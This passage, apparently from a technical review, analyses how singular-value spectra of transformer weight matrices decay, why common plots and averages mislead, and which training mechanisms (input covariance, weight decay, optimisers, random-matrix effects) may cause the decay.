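Lee's figures also show a curvature that a single exponent misses. LLaMA-3.2-1B's spectrum is flatter than a power law at the very top and falls faster further down. With 64 components, a pure power law with α = 3 puts 7 percent of the variance in the first component and needs 53 components to reach 90 percent. LLaMA-3.2-1B's first component carries slightly less, 6 percent, but the model needs only 38 components to reach 90 percent.

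Shihab and colleagues report much larger shares, with the top 1 percent of components holding 37.6 percent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B, 33.8 percent in Mistral-7B-v0.3, 41.3 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and 30.9 percent in Phi-3-Mini. They call these components the "upper tail", though elsewhere "tail" often means the small singular values. Under a pure power law over 4,096 components, these shares would put α a little above 2.

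Those numbers come from layers selected for concentration, so they do not describe typical layers. Shihab and colleagues chose only layers with a low fitted exponent and an above-median ratio of variance at the top to variance at the bottom. They also pooled attention heads with feed-forward matrices. In a head with 128 components, the top 1 percent means two components, which hold 8 percent of the variance in Lee's median Mistral-7B head. The two papers also differ on heads alone. Shihab and colleagues report a median participation ratio of 6.9 for query-key products in the Mistral layers that passed their theoretical check. A ratio that low requires the first component to hold at least 14 percent of the variance, compared with Lee's 4 percent. Layer selection may explain some of the gap, as may the position-dependent rotation that Shihab and colleagues include between the query and key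 matrices and Lee leaves out.

One of their reference figures is also hard to interpret. They report that the components between 89 and 90 percent of the way along the index hold 3.8 to 6.8 percent of the variance. This is impossible if the index starts at the largest component, because each of the 89 one-percent slices before it would hold at least as much and the total would pass 300 percent. The figure can only be right if the index starts at the smallest. I'd treat the 31 to 41 percent range as an upper-end estimate for deliberately chosen layers.

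There is little comparable data for the other matrix types. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) plots stable ranks by matrix type for Phi-2 and GPT-J, including the attention-output and feed-forward matrices, and describes them as generally small. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares pretrained models and finds that effective rank falls in the late layers, most clearly in the attention-output and down-projection matrices. The total squared weights of those two matrices rise with depth, so the matrices get larger as they become more concentrated. Neither result is a share of variance. No one seems to have published a table of top-16 shares for the attention-output, gate, up and down matrices of a current open model, although anyone with the weights could compute one in an afternoon.

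### How a plot misleads

Researchers usually show a spectrum as a scree plot, with the size of each component on the vertical axis and its rank on the horizontal. With linear axes, this plot tends to exaggerate the first few components.

The most common reason is a horizontal axis that stops early. In the α = 2 example with 4,096 components, component 50 has only 2 percent of the first component's variance, so the curve looks as if it has reached zero. A plot that ends there leaves out almost half of the total variance, which is spread over 4,046 components too small to see individually. Extending the axis doesn't help much, because readers compare heights, and the tail's large share comes from the number of components in it. Plotting the cumulative share of variance over all the components avoids the problem.

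*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) plots the 20 largest singular values of several models and attributes "a disproportionate share of spectral energy" to the top singular vectors of Gemma-2-2B. The plotted values show how the leading components compare with one another, but calculating their share of the total energy would also require the remaining singular values. Even in a random matrix, the top components carry a disproportionate share of the energy.

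The error gets worse when someone converts a truncated list into percentages by dividing each entry by the list's own sum. In the α = 2 example, the first component holds 11 percent of the variance, but dividing by the sum of the top 20 alone makes it appear to hold 28 percent. PCA software can produce this error without warning if the user requests 20 components and then normalises the output.

Using singular values instead of their squares has the opposite effect, lowering the top components' share. The top 16 components of the α = 2 matrix hold 38 percent of the sum of squares but only 5 percent of the sum of singular values. The same choice affects the entropy-based effective rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), which proposes a training penalty that makes weight matrices easier to compress, calculates this rank from unsquared singular values. For the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, that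 gives 3.4, while using squares gives 2.3.

Percentages of components also depend on what counts as a component. The median GPT-2 head in Lee's data has a third of its variance in its top 10 components. That is 16 percent of the 64 components the head can have, or 1.3 percent of the full product matrix's 768 singular values, including zeros. The smaller percentage makes the same head look far more concentrated.

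A high variance threshold can also make an ordinary spectrum seem concentrated. *VeFA* (2025), on adapting pretrained models to new tasks, reports that roughly the top two-thirds of directions capture more than 99 percent of the variance in CLIP ViT-B/16, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Medium, and concludes that a low-dimensional subspace carries most of each layer's representational power. But the top two-thirds of directions in a random square matrix capture about 97 percent of the variance, so for square matrices, at least, the reported figure is only slightly higher than chance would produce.

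The right noise baseline depends on a matrix's shape. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) shows this for weight updates, the differences between a model's weights before and after further training. Keeping 80 percent of the components preserves 95.8 percent of the variance in random matrices with the shapes of an OLMo model's, but 91.3 percent in random matrices with the more elongated shapes of two smaller models'. Keeping the same share in the real updates preserved 97.6 percent for OLMo and about 95 to 96 percent for the other two, but most of OLMo's apparent lead comes from the shapes of its matrices.

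A histogram of singular values has a different weakness, since it counts components without showing how much of the variance each one carries. *SMoA* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) compares histograms for three layers of Llama-2-7B with the Marchenko-Pastur curve. It says in one place that a substantial fraction of the singular values lie beyond the bulk, and in another that the pretrained spectrum is mostly confined to it. Neither description gives a share of variance. If one component in a hundred has ten times the variance of each of the others, it makes up 1 percent of the histogram but carries 9 percent of the total variance.

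Averages over layers can hide large differences between matrices. Suppose one matrix has a stable rank of 2 and another has a stable rank of 200. Their average is 101, which suggests a first component with about 1 percent of the variance. The actual shares are 50 and 0.5 percent, which average about 25 percent. *Q-First* gives a single figure per matrix type for a model with 28 layers, so the first component may well have a larger share in some layers than the table suggests. The weighting also affects the average. Xu tried several schemes and kept the one that best predicted the damage from compression, which weights each matrix's stable rank by its number of parameters. That is reasonable for prediction, but the large feed-forward matrices outweigh the attention matrices when both are averaged together.

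A very steep curve may be the spectrum of something other than weights, such as attention scores. Lee's paper also decomposes the attention scores that each head computes on real text, after subtracting each row's mean. The first component holds 41 to 72 percent of the variance in these scores, and 2 to 11 components reach 90 percent, while the weights of the same heads need 38 to 75. The scores depend on the text as well as the weights, and the inputs to a head occupy far fewer directions than the head could respond to.

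## Why does training produce this decay?

The inputs to a layer vary much more in a few directions than in most others. Each training step builds its change to a weight matrix from those inputs, so the matrix may take on the same pattern of decay. Researchers have proposed at least five other mechanisms, and several could act on the same matrix at once. Some require structured data, while others require only a penalty on large weights or a particular optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

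### Decay inherited from the inputs

For a single token with input x, let the error vector g be the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the layer's output Wx. The gradient with respect to W is then g xᵀ, a matrix of rank one. A batch of N tokens adds up N of them:

G = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + g_N x_Nᵀ

Plain gradient descent subtracts ηG from W, where η is the learning rate. Every row of G is a weighted sum of inputs, so the step cannot change how W treats a direction in which no input points. The squared singular values of G are the eigenvalues of GᵀG, which is the sum of (g_i·g_j) x_i x_jᵀ over all pairs of tokens. Suppose that the error vectors are isotropic, meaning that they point in every direction equally often, and that they are independent of one another and of the inputs. The terms with i ≠ j then average to zero, which leaves

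average of GᵀG = N × (mean squared length of g) × C

Here C is the average of x xᵀ, which equals the activation covariance if the inputs have mean zero. The update's squared singular values follow the eigenvalues of C, apart from some random-matrix spread. If the activation variance falls as k^(−s), the update's rank exponent β is s/2.

Activation spectra in transformers do decay in roughly this way. *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2025) reports power laws with s below 1, where s rises gradually from layer to layer and with fine-tuning. An s below 1 corresponds to a β below 0.5 and a tail exponent α above 2. Most of the exponents that He and colleagues fitted to weight matrices with a free cut-off are also above 2, but many unrelated spectra have exponents in that range too. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) fits activation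 spectra in models of up to 3.57 billion parameters. The fits cover ranks 100 to 200 in the smallest models and 400 to 800 in the largest, so they leave out the top components.

The isotropy assumption is doubtful. Liu and colleagues also found decaying gradient spectra, which they interpret as gradients becoming more isotropic as they propagate back from the output. If so, the assumption is least accurate near the output. The errors are not independent of the inputs either, because a model can learn only from errors that its inputs partly predict.

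In linear regression, suppose the correct outputs are W*x for some fixed matrix W*, and W starts at zero. The average gradient is (W − W*)C. Along an eigenvector of C with variance c_k, W reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−ηtc_k) of W* after t small steps of gradient descent. Early in training, this fraction is about ηtc_k, so if W* scales all directions equally, the singular values of W are proportional to c_k. Under isotropic errors they would be proportional to the square root of c_k, so β is twice as large here.

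However, this decay does not last as training continues. If two input directions have variances 1 and 0.01, the model has learned 63 percent of W* along the first and 1 percent along the second when ηt = 1. When ηt = 1,000, it has learned practically all of both. At convergence, W equals the input-output correlation matrix multiplied by the inverse of C, which cancels the input covariance. With a finite set of noisy examples, the remaining error in W is largest along the directions where the inputs vary least.

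Inheritance can therefore explain the decay in a finished model's spectrum only if training stops before the weak directions converge, or if the errors never vanish. Both are plausible for language models. No model can predict the next token with certainty, so the errors keep a random part, which would continue to add the structure of the input covariance to the weights even if the model learned nothing from it.

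The activation covariance of a hidden layer depends on the earlier layers' weights as well as on the data. When Liu and colleagues trained the same architectures with different batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each, the activation spectra differed even at equal loss. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that activation spectra in OLMo and Pythia models pass through three phases during pretraining rather than changing steadily in one direction. In contrast, the weight spectra that Zhang and colleagues tracked settled into their shape early. The two findings are compatible because weights accumulate updates from the whole of training, but they rule out the idea that weight spectra simply copy activation spectra step by step.

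Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, raise a broader objection. If the data alone set the power law, different architectures trained on the same dataset should have similar exponents, but the measured exponents differ.

### Strong patterns first

Even when its inputs have equal variance in every direction, a network can learn some parts of its task long before others. The standard example is a linear network with two weight matrices, A and B, whose output is ABᵀx. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, use this model as a drastically simplified attention layer, following earlier work by Saxe and colleagues. Each singular value of the input-output correlation matrix (s₁, s₂ and so on) is the strength of one pattern in the task.

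Suppose A and B start small, equal in size and aligned with the patterns. The learned strength a of a pattern with true strength s then obeys

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

with time in units set by the learning rate. The factor a comes from the product. The gradient for A contains B and vice versa, so a pattern that neither matrix represents yet hardly grows at all. Growth is exponential at first, at a rate of 2s, and levels off at a = s. A pattern that starts at a₀ reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), so strong patterns arrive first, each in a fairly sudden rise.

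With true strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the three components reach half their true strength at times 1.0, 1.9 and 3.5. At time 1.9 the learned strengths are about 4, 1 and 0.04, so the first component has 94 percent of the variance, compared with 76 percent in the finished solution. Unfinished training again makes the spectrum steeper than the task requires. If a single matrix W replaced ABᵀ, each strength would follow da/dt = s − a, and all three would grow in proportion to their true values from the start.

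*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* tracked singular values in several practical architectures, including transformers, and found a similar pattern, with the top values growing disproportionately. This fits sequential learning, but most of the other mechanisms would also make the top values grow fastest. Liu and colleagues ran a more specific test in *Spectral Lens*, training a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that step around a cycle, a task whose useful patterns are known waves. The energy of the model's activations was spread over many waves at first and later concentrated on a few. The test concerns activations in a toy task, but it connects concentration with learning identifiable patterns.

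The linear calculation has no attention in it. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, solved a model that does. One attention head, with the same matrix serving as query and key, learns from random Gaussian tokens to imitate a target head with a known matrix S₀. In the limit of many dimensions, with the number of examples growing as the square of the dimension, the learned query-key product has the same spectrum as

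a × [S₀ + δZ − ε]₊

Z is a symmetric matrix of random numbers, and the bracket lowers every eigenvalue by ε and sets any that fall below zero to zero. The scale a, the noise level δ and the threshold ε follow from the number of examples and the strength of weight decay. The spectra from training runs with the Adam optimiser in 100 to 400 dimensions matched the predictions well.

Boncoraglio and colleagues then gave the target a power-law spectrum, with its i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−γ) for γ above 1/2. As the number of examples grows, the threshold moves down the target's spectrum, and the head recovers weaker patterns. With few examples, the learned spectrum has isolated outliers above a noisy bulk, and as examples are added, these outliers accumulate into a heavy tail. In this setting, the tail consists of learned features, and its shape comes from the target.

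The theory assumes a power law in the task and shows how attention transmits it to the weights, but it does not show that language has such a power law. It matches real transformers only qualitatively, and its power-law results depend on a conjecture that extends the main formula beyond its original range. Boncoraglio and colleagues suggest that differences between the spectra of real attention layers would reflect differences in task structure rather than in architecture or optimisation. Hodgkinson and colleagues' observation about architectures is evidence against this, as are the optimiser experiments below.

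### A signal leaving the noise

Training adds learned components to the random initial weights, along with any noise. Components below a certain strength cannot be detected from the singular values.

Take a large square matrix X of independent random entries, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, and add one planted component θuvᵀ, with u and v of length one and independent of X. Suppose the sum has a singular value σ above 2, with singular vectors û and v̂. Writing out the equations for û and v̂ and eliminating the noise gives two conditions:

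û·u = θ h(σ) (v̂·v)  v̂·v = θ h(σ) (û·u)

where h(σ) is the average of σ/(σ² − x²) over the noise's singular values x. Both can hold only if θh(σ) = 1. For the quarter-circle spectrum of random matrices, h(σ) = (σ − √(σ² − 4))/2, which equals 1 at the edge of the bulk and falls towards 0 beyond it. A solution therefore exists only when θ is greater than 1, and it is

σ = θ + 1/θ  (û·u)² = (v̂·v)² = 1 − 1/θ²

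A similar calculation gives the expression for the overlap. Mathematicians call the sudden appearance of the outlier at θ = 1 the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who analysed it for covariance matrices.

| True strength θ | Observed singular value | Squared overlap with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 2 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
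| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

At θ = 2, noise makes the outlier a quarter larger than the true component and tilts each of its singular vectors 30 degrees away from the true direction. An outlier just beyond the edge is a real sign of structure, but its singular vectors are mostly noise.

A coordinated change can produce an outlier even when it is far too small to see in any single weight. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose random entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the bulk of the singular values ends at 2.56, and a planted component must exceed half that, 1.28, to produce an outlier. A component at this threshold changes a typical entry by about 0.0003, one sixty-fourth of the noise's standard deviation. The outlier may still hold little of the variance. A component planted at twice the threshold produces an outlier with about 0.15 percent of the total, compared with about 0.1 percent for the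 largest component of pure noise.

A single planted component produces only one outlier, so a smooth decay requires many planted components of graded strengths, and noise distorts their curve. If the kth component has true strength 8k^(−1/2) in units of the threshold, the first 63 components emerge as outliers. The first appears at 8.1 and the 49th at 2.02, a ratio of 4, although the true ratio is 7. The average observed rank exponent over that range is 0.36 instead of 0.5, so a fit to the outliers would make the learned part look flatter than it is.

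Boncoraglio and colleagues' formula has the same transition. The bulk of eigenvalues from symmetric noise of strength δ ends at 2δ, and a target eigenvalue larger than δ produces an outlier beyond that edge. If ε is at least 2δ, the subtraction removes the whole bulk and leaves only outliers.

*From SGD to Spectra* (2025) models singular values with an equation that combines gradient, noise and mutual repulsion, and tests it on a GPT-2 model, an image transformer and a simple feed-forward network. All three were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch. By the 400th batch, a persistent tail of large singular values had formed outside the Marchenko-Pastur range. The bulk had also shifted, so describing the spectrum as signals rising out of a fixed noise background is only approximate.

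A boundary between signal and noise also appears in how a whole model's weights change during training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, decomposed short runs of successive parameter updates and placed the boundary at the largest drop between neighbouring singular values. Two directions were above the boundary in a 51-million-parameter model, and three in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Because these directions describe changes across the whole model, they give little evidence of how many components stand out in any one matrix.

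### Weight decay on a product

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For a single matrix, this acts like a penalty on the sum of squared singular values. It reduces large components more than small ones in absolute terms but, in simple cases, keeps their proportions the same. An attention head is different because its query and key matrices act only through their product, as do its value and output matrices.

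Suppose one component of the product ABᵀ has singular value s, made from a contribution of size a in A and size b in B, with ab = s. Its cost under weight decay is (a² + b²)/2. This is never less than ab, and it equals ab when a = b. The cheapest way to build a component of size s therefore costs exactly s, and adding up the components gives

smallest value of (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 = σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …

where ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries and the σ's belong to the product. The right-hand side is the nuclear norm. Penalising it pushes each singular value down with the same force, whatever its size, so small ones reach zero.

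Kobayashi and colleagues proved that this equivalence applies during training as well as at the lowest-loss solution. For any differentiable loss, every local minimum with weight decay on A and B is also a local minimum with a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, restricted to the ranks the product can have. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the two losses approach each other exponentially fast if the weights stay bounded. Weight decay therefore starts pushing the product towards low rank long before training converges.

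In their simplest experiment, the product of two 5 × 5 matrices was trained to match a target with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In theory, weight decay of strength λ should subtract λ from each value, stopping at zero, and the runs confirmed this. With λ = 0.4, the values become 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the first component's share of the variance rises from 45 to 64 percent. With a single matrix, the same penalty would divide all five values by 1.4, leaving the shares unchanged.

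Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on associative recall, a task in which the model must retrieve the item paired with a given cue. They varied weight decay in the attention layers and kept it at 0.1 elsewhere. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both the value-output and query-key products. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, and the theory needs extra assumptions to cover it. They found signs of the same effect in the pretrained weights of LLaMA 2 and of image transformers. In language modelling, the lower rank could hurt performance, and using weaker decay in the attention layers than elsewhere sometimes helped. The concentration caused by weight decay is therefore not necessarily a sign that the model has found a simple solution.

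Subtracting a constant bends an already decaying spectrum downwards on log-log axes, most strongly at the small end, but does not turn a flat spectrum into a power law. When training reaches a minimum, A and B also share the product evenly, so each factor's singular values are the square roots of the product's. A query-key product with α = 2 would then come from query and key matrices with α = 3. Comparing the exponent of a product in one paper with that of a single matrix in another can therefore suggest a difference where none exists.

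The argument does not carry over directly to the feed-forward matrices, because a nonlinear function separates the up and down projections.

### What the optimiser adds

Heavy tails can come from the randomness of SGD even if the data have no such tails. Consider a regression with one weight w. For an example with input x and correct output y, the step is

w ← (1 − ηx²)w + ηxy

Each example has a different x, so the noise multiplies the weight w as well as adding to it. Repeated random multiplication gives the distribution of w a power-law tail, even if most steps shrink w. Suppose the factor is 1/2 with probability 4/5 and 2 with probability 1/5. The average of the squared factor is then (4/5)(1/4) + (1/5)(4) = 1. By a theorem of Kesten's, the probability that |w| exceeds a large value t therefore falls roughly as 1/t², provided the added term keeps w from settling at zero.

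Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, developed this mechanism for individual weights and left the step to singular values open. A heavy-tailed spectrum does not establish that the weights have heavy tails, although Gurbuzbalaban, Simsekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, treat it as an indication that they do. Independent weights with heavy enough tails produce such a spectrum, but correlations between weights without heavy tails can produce one too. Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that in modern models the eigenvalues have heavy tails and the weights do not. Adam, which is used to train most language models, divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size, so a large gradient cannot make a single weight jump in the way the calculation requires.

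Gradient noise is not necessary for this decay. Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, trained two-layer networks with 200 to 1,000 input dimensions on synthetic data, using the full dataset at every step. Adam's first step changes each weight by nearly the same amount, and the gradient determines only the sign. If the gradient is close to rank one, the signs form a rank-one pattern, and the update to an h × d matrix has a singular value of about η√(hd), where η is the learning rate. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a learning rate of 0.0003, this is about 1.2, just below the BBP threshold of 1.28 in the earlier example. Real gradients are less orderly and training usually starts with a lower learning rate, but a few steps in a consistent direction could push a component out of the bulk.

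A heavy tail appeared later in many of these runs. The delay grew with dimension roughly as d^0.77, so doubling the width lengthened it by about 70 percent, and a larger initial outlier shortened it. This formula explains about two-thirds of the variation in the delay (R² = 0.68). The definition of a heavy tail is loose, though. One of its conditions is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of at most 0.35, which the largest half of a pure noise spectrum would meet with a distance of about 0.17. The runs are therefore better evidence that the spectrum spreads from one outlier to many large values than that it follows a power law.

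Adam and AdamW gave very similar results in this study, whereas plain gradient descent never produced a heavy tail at the settings tested. According to Liu, earlier work by Kothapalli and colleagues did find heavy tails using full-batch gradient descent with large steps, so the choice of settings may matter. Adam's update rule alone does not guarantee a heavy tail. Liu shows that if every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, Adam's updates also stay at rank one and no spread occurs. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves that the spread does occur in an idealised Gaussian model, but explicitly does not claim this for arbitrary gradients.

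*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) also found that adaptive optimisers such as Adam are more likely to produce heavy-tailed spectra. In one experiment, a few large Adam steps followed by small SGD steps gave a heavy-tailed spectrum. Small Adam steps throughout gave a different spectrum and different learned features, so the data alone cannot explain the spectrum's shape.

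Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, would seem to remove the cause of the decay. It makes the singular values of each update equal and keeps the singular vectors, so the sizes of the update's components no longer follow the activation covariance. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) recommends such updates for layers whose inputs have low stable rank, as the normalised activations and feed-forward activations it measured did throughout training.

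However, even if every component of an update has the same size η, the components of the resulting weights can differ in size. Suppose one component recurs in every update and the others point in fresh random directions each time. After T steps, the recurring component has grown to ηT, while the random ones add up to a bulk whose largest singular value is near 2η√T. After 10,000 steps, these values are 10,000η and 200η. Under Muon, a component's size would reflect how consistently its direction recurs, and a model could still end up with a few dominant components.

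The measurements so far are of activations. In an ablation in *Spectral Lens*, batch size affected activation spectra under both optimisers, but Muon concentrated the spectra more sharply in the leading components and produced larger differences between batch sizes. The sharper concentration is the opposite of what we would expect if equalised updates flattened every spectrum. To test whether the weights show the same pattern, someone would still need to train the same language model with each optimiser and compare the weight spectra matrix by matrix.

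### A random-matrix model with restricted directions

Hodgkinson and colleagues model training as a noisy search that reduces the loss while staying close to the initial distribution, rather than following individual training steps. A temperature sets how much randomness remains. From this model they derive a probability density for the matrices of features that a network computes, then use it to study the eigenvalues of those matrices.

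The key step concerns eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of an ordinary random matrix repel one another because its eigenvectors can point anywhere. Hodgkinson and colleagues assume that a network's structure leaves its eigenvectors less freedom, which weakens the repulsion. For N eigenvalues, their density is proportional to

∏ λ_i^(−a) e^(−b/λ_i) × ∏ |λ_i − λ_j|^(κ/N)

with the second product taken over all pairs. The number κ sets the repulsion. As κ goes to infinity, the model returns the Marchenko-Pastur law, or its reciprocal for feature matrices. For a finite κ the eigenvalues can spread out further, and the tail becomes heavier as κ falls.

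For feature matrices, before any correlations in the training labels come in, the tail is a power law with

α = 1 + (κ/2)(1/c − 1)

where c, between 0 and 1, corresponds to the matrix's aspect ratio. With c = 1/2, a κ of 4 gives α = 3 and a κ of 2 gives α = 2. For weight matrices, the model gives a power law multiplied by an exponential cut-off, so the largest eigenvalues fall off faster than a pure power law would. The individual entries need no heavy tails, which agrees with the observation that counts against multiplicative noise.

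Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted the model to weight spectra of MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, trained with batch sizes from 1,000 images down to 5. The Marchenko-Pastur law, sometimes with outliers, was adequate for the larger batches. For the smaller ones, the best-fitting κ was finite and decreased as the batches got smaller. This reproduces the sequence of spectral shapes that Martin and Mahoney describe as phases of training. κ does not depend on the architecture alone, because every run used the same one. The model does not yet provide a way to calculate κ from a network's design and training settings. Until it does, a good fit shows only that restricted eigenvectors could have produced the observed spectrum.

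### Which mechanisms have been tested in transformers?

In transformers, weight decay is the only proposed cause that researchers have varied on its own and shown to change the rank of attention products.

| Mechanism | Evidence from transformers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from inputs | Power-law activation spectra in models of up to 3.57 billion parameters | No layer-by-layer comparison with weight updates |
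| Strong patterns first | Top singular values grow disproportionately; a toy transformer concentrates on the waves its task needs | Growth at the top fits several mechanisms |
| Signal leaving the noise | A tail forms outside the Marchenko-Pastur range within 400 batches in *From SGD to Spectra* | The bulk also moves, so the noise is not a fixed background |
| Weight decay on a product | Stronger decay lowers the rank of attention products | Does not cover feed-forward matrices |
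| Optimiser effects | Muon and Adam give different activation spectra | Controlled weight comparisons use small non-transformer networks |
| Restricted eigenvectors | None; the weight fits are to a small image classifier | κ is fitted, not calculated |

The spectra of Pythia's feed-forward matrices already looked like power laws at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. Weight decay acts too slowly to have produced this early shape. At a typical learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, AdamW would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 3 percent in that time. Inheritance, sequential learning and large early optimiser steps all act fast enough.

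Slow mechanisms are more plausible in attention heads. In OLMo 2, Borodin and colleagues found that the overall size of the weight matrices peaks at a training budget of around 100 billion tokens and is lower for longer budgets. At about the same budget, a substantial number of matrices with much lower effective rank begin to appear. Weight decay, which takes many steps to have an effect, could cause both changes, but so could the model learning weak patterns late in training. Training the same model for equally long with weaker weight decay on the attention matrices would help distinguish these explanations.

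## Can the same decay appear without meaningful structure?

Some of the mechanisms that produce spectral decay need structured data and others do not, so the decay alone leaves open whether a matrix has learned anything. A short argument shows how little the singular values settle. Write a trained matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the singular vectors, and multiply it on each side by a random rotation:

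W′ = Q₁WQ₂ = (Q₁U) Σ (Q₂ᵀV)ᵀ

W′ has exactly the same singular values as W, and therefore the same shares of variance, effective rank and fitted exponent. But its singular vectors point in random directions, so an input that W turned into a useful output produces an arbitrary one under W′. For a matrix of side 4,096, the cosine similarity between the entries of W and W′ is typically about 1/4,096, the same as for two unrelated random matrices. The spectrum alone therefore does not determine what a matrix does or whether its directions mean anything.

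Specifying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 16.8 million numbers. Only 4,096 of them, or 0.02 percent, are singular values, and the rest determine the directions of the singular vectors. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which is about hiding a model's weights from the people who jointly train and run it, considers rotating a weight matrix on one side. Someone who sees the rotated matrix still has the original's singular values and right singular vectors, but the paper concludes that they learn nothing useful about the original because the left singular vectors are scrambled.

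A matrix can also have meaningful structure when its singular values don't decay. For example, a permutation matrix performs an exact operation, reordering the coordinates of its input, yet all its singular values equal 1.

The argument assumes that the rest of the network stays the same. The same rotation applied to the outputs of a head's query and key matrices cancels when the model compares queries with keys, at least in models that don't rotate queries and keys by position. Scrambling a matrix also doesn't always harm the model. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) builds on earlier findings that some layers can be given new random weights with no noticeable loss of accuracy, presumably because the network hardly relied on those layers.

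Fine-tuning is a milder example of similar spectra with different behaviour. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two models derived from it, one trained to follow instructions and one trained on long chains of reasoning from a larger model. In both, the main singular values were close to the originals multiplied by a single constant, except in the reasoning model's attention-output matrices, where the factor was higher. The input and output singular vectors had rotated in nearly the same way. He and Cao argue that such coordinated rotations preserve the structure formed in pretraining, and that random rotations would not.

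*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes a harsher intervention, a perturbation of fixed strength that sent chosen input directions to random outputs. Perturbing the directions that hold the first 20 percent of the variance sharply reduced the language model's general ability. The perturbation also changes the singular values, so it is not a pure rotation, but the result confirms that the model depends on which output each input direction leads to.

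### What a departure from randomness establishes

Defenders of spectral analysis can reply that trained spectra differ from those of noise. In a random matrix of side 4,096, chance moves the largest singular value by well under 1 percent around the Marchenko-Pastur edge, so it does not explain a value twice as large. The Marchenko-Pastur law applies to matrices whose entries are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and no very heavy tail. A clear departure from the law shows that at least one of these conditions fails, and if they all held at initialisation, training must have changed at least one of them.

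The rotation argument doesn't refute this reply, but the reply doesn't support any claim about function. W′ violates the Marchenko-Pastur law exactly as W does, because its entries also depend on one another, yet it is useless to the model. Rejecting independent noise gives evidence about how a matrix was produced, but showing what the matrix does requires evidence from outside the spectrum. An example is the overlap that Staats and colleagues found between outlying singular vectors and the main directions of the activations, which a random rotation would destroy.

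*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* treats any departure from its random baseline as a sign of learned structure "by construction". That is true only if structure includes a shift in the average weight or a single unusually large entry, neither of which is necessarily meaningful.

### A constant offset

Take a matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation σ and add the same number μ to every entry. The added part has rank one, with both singular vectors spread evenly over all coordinates. In a large matrix, its share of the variance is

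share = μ² / (μ² + σ²)

When the mean μ of the entries equals their standard deviation σ, a single component holds half the variance. In a matrix of side 4,096 with σ = 0.02, its singular value is about 82, compared with 2.56 at the edge of the bulk, and the second component holds only 0.05 percent of the variance. A mean of a tenth of σ would be hard to notice in a histogram of the weights, but it still produces a clear outlier. The first singular value is then more than three times the edge, although its component holds only 1 percent of the variance.

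A dominant component might have no effect on the model's output. GPT-2 subtracts each vector's mean before applying the query, key, value and up matrices. If we fold the learned gains into one of these matrices, its inputs always sum to zero. A constant offset in the folded matrix multiplies that sum, so it adds nothing to the output, even though it could account for half the matrix's variance.

Subtracting the average entry, or the average row as PCA does, removes the offset. *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (Mengda Li and two co-authors, 2026) treats the related problem of a dataset contaminated by a shift in the mean. In the limit of large data, the original principal directions remain despite the contamination, so an analyst can identify the extra component and remove it without losing the others.

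### A few oversized entries

A matrix with only one non-zero entry has rank one, and its only non-zero singular value is that entry's absolute value. Adding such a matrix to noise produces an outlying singular value if the entry is above a threshold, which is 1.28, or 64 standard deviations, in the example with σ = 0.02. The largest of 16.8 million Gaussian entries is usually only about 5.4 standard deviations from zero, so Gaussian noise practically never contains an entry that large, but heavy-tailed noise can.

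Suppose the entries are independent and the probability that one exceeds a size t falls as t^(−ν). The k-th largest entry is then proportional to k^(−1/ν). Where single entries set the top singular values, the rank exponent β is therefore 1/ν and the tail exponent is

α = 1 + ν/2

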